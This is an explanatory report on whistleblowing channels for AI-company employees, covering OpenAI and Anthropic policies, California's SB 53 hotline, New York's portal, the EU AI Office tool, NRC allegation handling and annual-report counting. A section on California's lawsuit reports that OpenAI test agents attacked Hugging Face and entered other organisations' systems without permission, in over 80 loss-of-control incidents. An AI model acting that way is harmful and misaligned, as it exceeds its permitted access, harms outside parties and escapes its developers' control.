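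OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, the compliance team and subject experts review whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may pass the concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over but gives no timeframe.

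The same facts can count as both a safety concern and misconduct. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as a safety concern, but it lists violations of AI safety law as misconduct. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so an employee who reports such a breach should call it a violation of law, because she is then more likely to get an investigator and a date.

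The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI criticisms of its earlier three-page policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It also pointed out that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly sharing that SB 53 requires. The gap is wider than AIWI suggests for safety concerns, because the policy mentions a 30-day update only for misconduct. OpenAI has these statutory duties whatever its policy contains, and may well meet them in practice, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect monthly updates.

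The policy also matters to an employee who is considering a report outside the company. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to any authority without notifying the company, and mentions the California hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". However, it treats taking documents out of its IT system as misconduct unless the law protects the act. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which remains forbidden except in a protected disclosure. An employee who wants to attach internal files to an outside report should first ask a lawyer which ones she may take.

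Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel, which would be unusually generous. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

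AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is generous, because the company published it two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic did go further than OpenAI in one respect by committing to monitor and review how well its policy works.

Other companies have published much less. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own and relies on Google's Code of Conduct, which includes a no-retaliation clause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked xAI why its policy was private, and xAI answered that the policy applied only to its employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing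 policies* (2025). Outsiders can't check a private policy, and job applicants can't compare it with another company's, though it isn't necessarily a bad policy.

### California's hotline

The Attorney General must run a telephone hotline for anyone who has information about a possible violation of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The text of this requirement, which dates from January 2004 according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, does not mention dangers that break no law. SB 53 fills that gap for covered employees by letting them use the hotline for either kind of protected report.

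The California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline is 1-800-952-5225, which the California Department of Industrial Relations lists in its workplace notice. The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate government authority, but no one has to acknowledge the report or tell the caller the outcome. If the caller gives no name or contact details, staff can't ask follow-up questions.

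Section 1102.7, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General or the agency handling a call to California's hotline to keep the information confidential, including the identity of the caller and the employer she names, but only "during the initial review". The section doesn't define when that review ends. It also covers only what someone discloses through the hotline, so a person who writes a letter to the Attorney General instead may not have this protection. LawAI writes that California's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, which is wrong about confidentiality for the hotline but right about anonymity. A caller can decline to give her name, but no rule requires the staff to accept an anonymous call or provides a way to answer one.

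After the initial review, the caller has weaker safeguards. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when it shares a report, but the reporter's identity is not among the listed considerations. The caller would be wise to ask at the start of the call who will see her name, and to leave identifying details out of any later written account.

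Calling early has no obvious legal cost, because the call cannot by itself start the clock on a statute of limitations.

California also has a portal for critical safety incidents, run by its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public and developers can report there confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The portal suits an employee who knows of an incident that her company has hidden, but it is less useful for warning about something that hasn't happened yet.

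### The undefined "federal authority"

It is an open question whether "a federal authority" includes Congress, and LawAI knows of no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Legal 500 similarly describes a lack of clear, safe ways to bring AI concerns to the federal government. An employee could therefore make a fully protected report to an agency that has no power to act on it.

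For now, she would do better to choose an agency based on what else her evidence shows. If the company has misled investors about safety, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an interest in the case and an established whistleblower programme. The order of reporting matters because, as AIWI notes, under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, people who report only inside the company are not protected by the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law behind that programme.

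OpenAI's policy says staff may report to outside authorities, including Congress, which California's law does not clearly cover, without retaliation. But AIWI found no binding language in the policy that would make this promise enforceable beyond what statutes already guarantee, so the policy alone would be a weak basis for briefing a senator.

### New York's portal and the September alert

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal development practices. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert covers any worker with relevant inside knowledge and names no company or investigation. James directed workers to her office's existing whistleblower portal, where they can file without giving their names.

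When the portal opened in 2019, users first had to download Tor, a browser that hides where a connection comes from by routing it through several other computers. They could then submit a complaint and upload files, according to Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft's *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal*. The portal then issued a unique code that they could use to refer to the complaint in later messages (Lowenstein Sandler, 2019). This solves a problem that the California hotline leaves open, because a New York official can ask an anonymous reporter which test she means, provided that she keeps the code and checks for messages. James's office has not announced a deadline for replying.

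It is less clear whether the office wants reports of dangers that break no law. Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, describes the alert as covering "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct, while The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) quotes it as "dangerous and potentially illegal activity". The difference probably won't stop anyone from filing, but the office can bring a case only over a breach of law. James named the SHIELD Act, which is the state's data-security law, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as possible grounds. Companies can't breach the RAISE Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

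People outside New York should check whether they are protected before using the portal. Section 1107.1 does not list other states' attorneys general as recipients of protected reports, so a Californian who used the portal to report a danger that broke no law would have no claim under that section.

### The European AI Office's tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission, it is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems over which the office has enforcement powers. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without revealing who they are.

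The AI Act whistleblower tool is the only one of the four outside channels with a full timetable. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells her what it has done. The second deadline may be the most useful one for an employee in a hurry, since she learns in less than three weeks whether to try another channel.

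AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so its assessment isn't independent, and it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice. Judging by their web addresses, the AI Office's tool and OpenAI's Integrity Line appear to run on the same brand of reporting software, so the main difference for an employee is who will read the report.

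Someone working in San Francisco can use the tool too, but if her contract is under California law, EU law doesn't protect her from retaliation. She has to rely mostly on anonymity and the office's promise of confidentiality.

An employee could easily pick the wrong form, because the AI Office also runs a complaint tool for the general public. The European Commission requires people who use that tool to identify themselves, and it cannot be used for complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models. An employee who used it to report a frontier model's missing safety test would give her name, but her complaint would not be accepted.

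### One concern in two channels

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published framework to test every new model on 200 cyberattack tasks before release. On 26 February 2027, it releases a model and publishes a transparency report describing the test as complete. An evaluator knows that her team stopped after 60 tasks. She is a covered employee, and both the false statement and the missing tasks violate SB 53, so the law protects her if she tells either the company or the Attorney General.

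Before an employee sends a report, she should count how many other people know what it contains. Suppose 120 employees can open the test logs. If she writes only that the logs contradict the published claim, a manager guessing at random has less than a 1% chance of identifying her. If she adds that a team leader stopped the test to save the release date, which he said in a meeting of nine people, the chance rises to one in nine. If she also mentions a warning that only four people saw before it was deleted from the draft report, it rises to one in four. The manager can then rule out the two who deleted it, leaving two. If she also objected in the meeting, he can almost certainly identify her.

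The whistleblower could be identified without anyone breaking into the reporting software because her report contained a fact that few people knew. Hiding metadata and using Tor protect against someone tracing the connection, but not against identification from the report's contents. Her follow-up messages can also identify her, since each answer may contain a detail that further narrows the group of possible sources.

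She is safest pointing to evidence that many people can see. "Compare the published claim with the logs of the February test" doesn't identify anyone in particular, and it gives an investigator what he needs because the logs prove the point. If the only evidence were what the team leader said in the meeting, she would have to choose between exposing herself and sending a vague report. OpenAI, for example, warns that it may be unable to investigate reports that are too vague.

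She files internally on Monday 1 March. If her company kept to OpenAI's targets for misconduct, it would acknowledge the report by Wednesday. The law entitles her to an update on the investigation by about 1 April. The board may hear about it much later. If the company last shared disclosures with its directors in February, it could arguably satisfy the quarterly rule by sharing hers as late as 30 June, four months after the release. But the company can run the missing 140 tasks and correct its own report within days if it wants to, which no state official could do.

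If she calls the hotline on the same Monday, the staff must keep her name and her employer's name confidential while they first review the call, and must refer it to the right authority. Nobody has to update her by 1 April, so she should explain during the call where the logs are and how to reach her, perhaps through a lawyer. Her managers may not learn of the report for months. But once an investigator asks the company for the logs of that test, they will realise that someone has talked and can start guessing which of the same 120 people it was.

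Anonymity could also hurt her in court. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision, which is hard if she can't prove that any manager knew or suspected she wrote it. She should keep proof that the report was hers, such as the login code or the date of the call.

### Company or regulator first

According to AIWI, in 2021 people in 75% of successful SEC cases had first reported inside their company, and 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done the same. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC.

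The two figures don't describe the same group, since one covers successful cases and the other covers retaliation. A company also can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about, so a gap of this kind would appear even if managers treated internal reporters fairly well. Many people who report internally tell their manager openly. The figures are a good reason not to do that with a serious allegation, but they are weak evidence about an anonymous line with monthly updates.

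The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. Its leader is a lawyer who represents SEC whistleblowers, which may bias the advice. OpenAI recommends using internal channels because, it says, judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. The company prefers to hear about concerns first, but its argument has some merit, since colleagues can quickly tell whether a worrying result is real, while an official may need weeks to understand the test.

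The best guide is probably a question from AIWI's checklist for insiders, whether senior managers already know about the problem. If a test failed because of a mistake they would want to correct, the internal process is faster and less hostile. If they knew and went ahead anyway, an employee who reports internally mostly just warns them that someone objects. She also weakens any later outside report, because the company will suspect whoever complained before. In that case she should go outside first, or at least have her outside report ready before she files the internal one.

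Some insiders speak in public instead. On 5 October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified before the New York City Council, according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). They gave up any anonymity by doing so. The Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, which might encourage more people to report while they are still employed.

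### Getting advice before reporting

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. It recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, even internally. Company lawyers are no substitute because they act for the company. An outside lawyer can read the employee's confidentiality and equity agreements, tell her which documents she may keep, and check which laws protect her. The lawyer can also receive a regulator's questions on her behalf.

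An employee who cannot afford a lawyer can look for free help in AIWI's online Contact Hub, which lists organisations and lawyers who help whistleblowers at no charge. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) also refers readers to the Hub for lawyers who handle AI cases. AIWI helps insiders get grants for their legal defence as well. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

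An employee who is unsure whether her concern is technically sound can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI. It lets her anonymously question independent experts whom she and AIWI choose together. She has to word her question without revealing confidential information. The evaluator, for instance, could ask whether 60 tasks out of 200 are enough to rule out a dangerous ability, without naming the model or the company. She should keep strictly to that limit, because section 1107.1 does not protect disclosures to AIWI or its experts.

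## Receiving, assessing and acting on a report

Suppose the evaluator who knows that her company ran only 60 of its 200 promised tests calls California's hotline on 1 March 2027. An official must record her report, decide which office is responsible, judge how urgent the matter is, and find someone who can tell whether 60 tests were enough. The office may then refer the case elsewhere or investigate it, and somebody should tell her the outcome and close the file. A report can get lost at any of these steps, and she will usually see only indirect signs of this from outside.

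| Step | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The official who took the call never passes it on | The caller gets no reference number, and nobody can find her report when she calls again |
| Jurisdiction | Each office assumes that another is responsible | Several offices have heard of the report, but none can name an official in charge |
| Urgency | Staff take reports in order of arrival | The company releases the model before anyone has read the warning about it |
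| Technical assessment | Nobody in the office can interpret the evidence | Officials ask about contracts and dates but never about the tests |
| Referral | The office hands the concern to the company and accepts its answer | Managers start asking who complained before any official has looked at the evidence |
| Investigation | The case drifts until the evidence is gone | The expected finishing date keeps moving, or nobody sets one |
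| Feedback | The office stops replying | The whistleblower learns the outcome from the news |
| Closure | Staff answer an easier question than the one she asked | The final letter leaves out one of her concerns |

SB 53 sets no procedure for receiving, assessing or acting on a report. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has written rules for nearly all of these steps. They fill more than 70 pages in *Management of Allegations* (2024), the version listed as active in *Volume 8*, the NRC's index of such rules.

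### From the first call to the review board

The NRC calls a report an allegation, meaning an unconfirmed claim that something is wrong in an activity the agency regulates. Any NRC employee may receive one, so all employees get training, normally within 30 days of starting work. Staff don't accept information off the record, and they don't reject a concern for being minor or poorly documented. They can also open an allegation themselves based on something they see in a newspaper or on social media.

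Whoever receives the allegation should write it up and send it to the office's allegation coordinator within five calendar days. The coordinator gives it a number and enters each concern separately in a database that contains no names. Staff can't close the file until they have closed every concern in it.

A caller who won't give the NRC her name can agree a code word with the official and use it later to prove that she is the same person. California's hotline could do the same now, without new software or a new law, and it would fix much of the problem of not being able to question anonymous callers. The NRC's handling of phone numbers is less attractive. If the caller's number shows on the display, the official writes it down, tells her so, and asks whether the agency may call it if public safety requires. Some callers will find that alarming, and the NRC asks its staff to watch for signs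 that the practice puts people off.

The coordinator can refer a matter directly to another agency if it clearly belongs there, and tells the person who raised it where it has gone. Every other matter gets a quick check for what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue, which is a possible threat to the public so immediate or significant that the company needs to act promptly. If there is one, managers may contact the plant before any formal meeting.

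Other allegations go to an Allegation Review Board, normally within 30 calendar days of receipt. A senior manager chairs it, and the coordinator and at least one other official from the responsible office attend. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately or retaliated against an employee. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, decides how staff will check it, assigns the work, estimates a completion time and records its reasons. If technical questions are still open after six months, the board must meet on the case again, and then roughly every four months.

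If the evaluator had called an agency with these rules, the official would have passed on her report by 6 March. By 31 March, the board would have met and she would have received a letter of acknowledgement. These deadlines are much better than none, but her company released the model on 26 February, so the public would have been using it for 33 days by 31 March. Because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades, an AI authority that adopted the NRC's timetable would have to shorten it or treat far more reports as urgent.

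### Asking the company about itself

NRC staff can check a concern through their own technical review, an inspection, or the results of another agency's investigation. They can also write to the company and ask it to investigate. The NRC tells staff to do this whenever possible and appropriate, and in every urgent case, because the company is responsible for safety and can reach the people, equipment and documents fastest.

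The drawback is that the company then investigates itself and learns that someone has complained. In 2009 POGO, an American watchdog group, objected to the NRC's policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the company and argued that it should refer as few as possible. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) included changes that a review panel had recommended after studying how the agency handled allegations about inattentive security guards.

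NRC staff still ask the company about an allegation by default, but the current rules limit this. Except in urgent cases, staff generally shouldn't write to the company if the details would reveal who complained, if managers could use the letter to undermine an investigation, or if the allegation concerns the senior people who would receive it. The company must show that its reviewers were qualified and independent, and justify how many people they interviewed and how many records they sampled. NRC staff then verify part of the answer another way, for example by confirming that a calculation the company cites exists.

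These limits don't fully answer POGO's objection, but they make it harder for a company to get away with a careless or false reply. An AI authority needs them even more, because an office with few technical staff will be tempted to let the company do the analysis. In the evaluator's case, senior managers may have approved the false statement, so the authority shouldn't start by writing to them. An official could instead demand the logs of every safety test from the past six months, which would include the February test without pointing to it.

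When the board suspects deliberate wrongdoing, a separate Office of Investigations can take over. It spends 90 days on preliminary work before setting a completion date, and it informs the Department of Justice if it substantiates the case. For a plausible retaliation claim, the agency normally offers mediation first. The NRC says the aim is to settle within 90 days of both sides agreeing to take part. An employee has 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. Mediation doesn't extend that deadline, so an employee who waits for the outcome could lose her legal claim.

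### Identity, feedback and closure

The NRC's practice is to neither confirm nor deny that a particular person made an allegation. Only staff who need the person's name for their work should learn it. Inspectors can examine the problem during a routine inspection and write it up without mentioning the allegation.

Staff have to explain the limits of this protection, preferably during the first conversation. The agency may reveal a name to deal with an urgent threat, obey a court order, inform Congress or another agency, or investigate wrongdoing. When someone alleges retaliation, the agency always gives their name to the employer, because it couldn't investigate otherwise. A frightened source can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, though not for a retaliation claim, and even the agreement has exceptions. Callers who hear these exceptions can decide what to leave out. Callers to California's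 hotline, however, know only that confidentiality lasts through an "initial review" of unknown length.

The acknowledgement letter restates the concerns, which lets the whistleblower correct any misunderstanding before staff spend months on the wrong question. The agency should then update her at least every 180 days while the case is open. This is the weakest part of the timetable, because a large AI developer must give an anonymous employee monthly updates, while someone who went to a regulator with the NRC's rules could wait six times as long.

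To close a concern, staff have to decide whether it was valid or conclude that they lack the information to tell. If the facts were right but did not amount to a safety problem, staff should acknowledge both in the closing letter. If the whistleblower thinks the answer is wrong or incomplete, the board meets again and normally replies within 30 days. This takes little effort and helps catch mistakes, since she knows better than anyone whether staff answered her question. Letters about security weaknesses are an exception, and for the most sensitive ones the agency repeats the concern without revealing its conclusion. Reports about stolen model weights or help with weapons would probably need similar treatment.

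The NRC also accepts concerns about conditions that break no rule. Suppose workers at a plant are afraid to mention safety problems to their managers. No regulation forbids this, so the agency can't issue a notice of violation. Staff evaluate the concern anyway, use the result in assessing the plant, and may send the company a formal letter about it. An AI authority could handle a report of a catastrophic danger the same way, by investigating before it decides whether it has any power to act.

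### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear plant can't operate without the NRC's permission. If an allegation bears on a pending licence, staff have to assess it before the decision and say whether it justifies a delay. An AI developer needs no licence to release a model in California, so officials who receive a warning the week before a release have no licence to withhold.

The NRC also has resident inspectors, who are based at the plants and hear about open allegations there without learning who made them. They can check a suspect valve on their normal rounds. California has no equivalent inspectors inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Almost any question from the state will be unusual enough to make managers wonder what prompted it, so an AI authority would find it much harder to keep the NRC's promises about protecting the identity of people who report.

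An NRC engineer can usually check a complaint against detailed technical requirements that the agency wrote or approved, but an official assessing the evaluator's report has only the framework that her company wrote. He may be able to use it to prove that the company skipped 140 tests, but not to determine whether the model is dangerous.

Reports about AI are in one respect easier to investigate than reports about nuclear reactors, because much of the evidence is digital. Investigators can examine copies of logs without visiting a site, and with access to the model they could run the missing tests themselves from an office, which is impossible with a reactor test.

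The nuclear model is also changing. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC is shifting resources away from oversight. It will document fewer findings of very low safety significance and wants regional inspectors to be able to work on licensing. The allegation procedure depends on those inspectors, so it may soon work less well than the 2024 rules suggest.

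### What the AI authorities can do

California's hotline staff must refer each call to the right authority, but the right authority for a dangerous AI model isn't obvious. If the evaluator's missing tests concealed a model's ability to shut down hospital computers, the Attorney General would need to know because the company broke the law, and the Office of Emergency Services because it prepares for disasters. The likely failure is that lawyers treat her call as a penalty case and nobody warns the emergency planners. A small joint board, modelled on the NRC's, could prevent this, since the Attorney General may already share employees' reports with other state agencies.

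Both offices are short of people who could judge the tests. The Attorney General's AI oversight programme only began in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services has gained at least one specialist, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to manage their own risks while government bodies verify their claims. They think that early choices, including how to triage information about incidents, will shape California's approach for years, and that the state still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. Another co-author has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. A few job changes prove little, but regulators and companies are recruiting from the same small group.

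The Attorney General's powers are least certain when a danger breaks no specific rule. On a narrow reading, the office can seek penalties only for violations of SB 53, so it could respond to a lawful model that appears dangerous only by alerting the Governor, the Legislature or a federal agency. On a wider reading, it can also use California's general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which don't depend on any AI statute. The office can't change by regulation which developers SB 53 covers, because legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis.

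New York's Attorney General has had a new unit, ASSET, since 17 November 2026, which The Legal 500 takes as a sign that states will bring more AI cases. The unit is too new to judge by results, and it will have more to enforce once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The European AI Office has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the European Commission, acting through the office, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and have a provider restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also covers the case that is uncertain in California. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. In principle, the AI Office could run the evaluator's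 missing 140 tests and act on the results, but it may not have enough skilled staff to do that quickly.

### California's case against OpenAI

A court is now considering the wider reading of the Attorney General's powers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026).

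By early September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI. He already had some leverage over the company. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' summary of POLITICO's reporting, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At the end of September, he served the company with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

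Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither of them brought directly under SB 53:

- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
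- A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case, because it treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it hurts someone, and the hack is not known to have done so. The general laws have no such threshold. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, the Attorney General will be able to act on some dangers that no AI statute covers, which would make employees' reports of them more useful. But the state is relying on a cyberattack that has already happened, and a judge might be much less willing to call a model a nuisance because an employee predicts that it will cause harm.

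California wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, one for each occasion, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The count could be far higher if, for example, the court treated every misleading statement as a separate violation, but the orders would probably still matter more to the company than the penalties.

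Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these incidents are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported to the state, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

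None of the news reports about the suit mentions a whistleblower. The office went from subpoena to lawsuit in about seven weeks, but it began with a public incident and substantial admissions by the company, and an employee's confidential warning would provide neither. Bonta's office still complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward through its website, but an OpenAI employee may be better protected if she calls the hotline instead.

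## Deciding what the annual report counts

Suppose that in April 2027, California officials finish their first review of the evaluator's call about the 140 missing tests. Her call should then appear, without her name, in the Attorney General's January 2028 annual report. It could add zero, one or two to the total, because the Legislature described the annual report in a single sentence and left the counting rules to the Attorney General's office.

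### The sentence behind the report

Subdivision (d) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to produce a report every year from 1 January 2027 with "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees. The annual report covers employee reports made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, Chapter 5.1 of the Labor Code, that the Attorney General has reviewed "since the preceding report".

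The office must remove identities ("anonymized") and combine individual reports into totals ("aggregated"). The Legislature did not specify which totals, and it did not ask for the number of investigations, how long they took, or a breakdown of reports by type of concern. A report containing a single number would arguably comply. The next paragraph of the subdivision limits what the office may publish, for example to protect trade secrets and employees' confidentiality, but does not require it to publish anything more.

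"Reviewed" is the most important undefined word, and it has at least three possible meanings. Suppose an official reads the evaluator's report on 3 March 2027, the office finishes its initial assessment on 15 April, and investigators finish their work in February 2028. If "reviewed" means read or initially assessed, her report belongs in the January 2028 annual report. If it means fully investigated, her report belongs in the January 2029 edition, published 22 months after she called. Initial assessment is probably the best definition, because by then the office knows what the report is about, and the public doesn't have to wait for the investigation to end before the report is counted.

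Counting at that point would also allow the office to leave out the outcome of the investigation into the missing tests. The investigation would end after her report had appeared in a total, and the next annual report covers only reports reviewed since the last one. The office can easily fix this by adding a short update on matters from earlier years.

The word "reviewed" also matters because SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to review employees' reports. It does require the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send it. If a warning goes unread in the Attorney General's office for two years, two annual reports will omit it and still be accurate.

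The first report has no earlier report to count from, so the period it covers presumably starts on 1 January 2026, when the whistleblower chapter took effect. Each later report covers the time since the previous report rather than a calendar year. If the office files one report on time and the next ten weeks late, the second will cover more than 14 months. The office should print the dates of the period beside the total.

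### Delivery and publication

The Attorney General must send the report to the Governor and the Legislature. Although subdivision (d) does not mention the public, it requires delivery to the Legislature under California's *Government Code section 9795*, which requires state agencies to post the reports they file under it on their own websites. The report must include a web address for downloading it and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy.

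So delivering the annual report should make it public, even though the employees' reports behind it are exempt from public-records requests. But Section 9795 sets no deadline for posting and no penalty for an agency that fails to post. Someone who can't find the report online can ask the Attorney General's office for it or try the California State Library, which is the final repository.

The agency must write a summary of no more than one page and send it to every member of the house or houses concerned. Members get the full report only if they ask for it, so most will see only the summary. The definitions therefore belong on the summary page. If the summary gives a total of 13 and the explanation of what that includes is on page six of the full report, most of the Legislature will probably never read it.

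Filing the report is simple. Agencies email copies to an official in each house and to the Legislature's own lawyers, according to the California Legislature's *Filing Reports*. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* shows that when the California State University filed its 2024 report on sexual harassment, the Assembly recorded the date, title and legal basis, and passed the report to the committees on public safety and higher education. A similar entry should appear when the Attorney General files.

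The first report is due on 1 January 2027, so the Attorney General has not missed any deadline yet. In August 2026 the official register of agency reports had no filing date for the report. The register's entry, the California Legislature's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same due date for every year until 2038 and no end date for the requirement.

Anyone checking in January should search the register for the section number. The register's description is missing a few words and begins "Covered employees made pursuant to Chapter 5.1". It contains neither "whistleblower" nor "artificial intelligence", so a search for either term could easily miss it.

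### Concerns that never reach the total

The largest omission is probably the disclosures that employees make only to their own company. An engineer's disclosure through the anonymous internal process may delay a release by a month, but the company has to share it only with its officers and directors. Large developers don't have to tell the state how many such disclosures they receive.

Internal disclosures could still enter the count by accident. The internal process is part of the same chapter of the Labor Code, so an employee who uses it is making a report under that chapter. If investigators obtained that disclosure from the company and read it, it would literally be a covered employee's report that the Attorney General had reviewed. The Legislature probably didn't intend this. The office should exclude such documents and state that it does, because one subpoena could otherwise add dozens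 of reports to a year's total.

Reports to federal authorities are missing for a similar reason. SB 53 protects the employee who makes one, but California's Attorney General can review it only if someone forwards it. Luskin points out that the Act doesn't specify which agencies may receive these reports, so the office has no fixed list of agencies to ask for their numbers. Reports to New York's portal are missing too, and there may be many of them. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* predicts that the September alert will bring complaints from current and former employees, contractors and others with inside knowledge.

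Some reports that reach the Attorney General won't be counted because of who sent them. A recruiter who reveals that a safety team has two members instead of ten isn't a covered employee, so her report falls under the older section 1102.5 and is left out of the total. A report from a contractor who tested a model for biological risks is left out too. This gap is serious if the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* is right that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that if too many people had the protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. This argument for limiting the protections gives no reason to leave contractors' reports out of the statistics.

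A report can also be left out of the count because of its subject. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Suppose a covered employee had told the Attorney General in June 2026 that test agents were getting into other companies' systems, but had no reason to expect a catastrophe or suspect a breach of SB 53. Her report would probably not have been counted, even though it would have given the office excellent evidence for its lawsuit.

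Staff may also exclude reports by misreading the law. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, but the San Francisco Public Press published a table that incorrectly lists no such protection. A hotline worker who made the same mistake would discard warnings that the channel exists to collect.

Finally, the annual count can miss reports that are referred elsewhere. If staff refer a hotline call to another agency before assessing it, the Attorney General arguably has not reviewed it, even though the other agency has. The office would do better to treat deciding where to send a call as a review, since someone has to understand a report to refer it.

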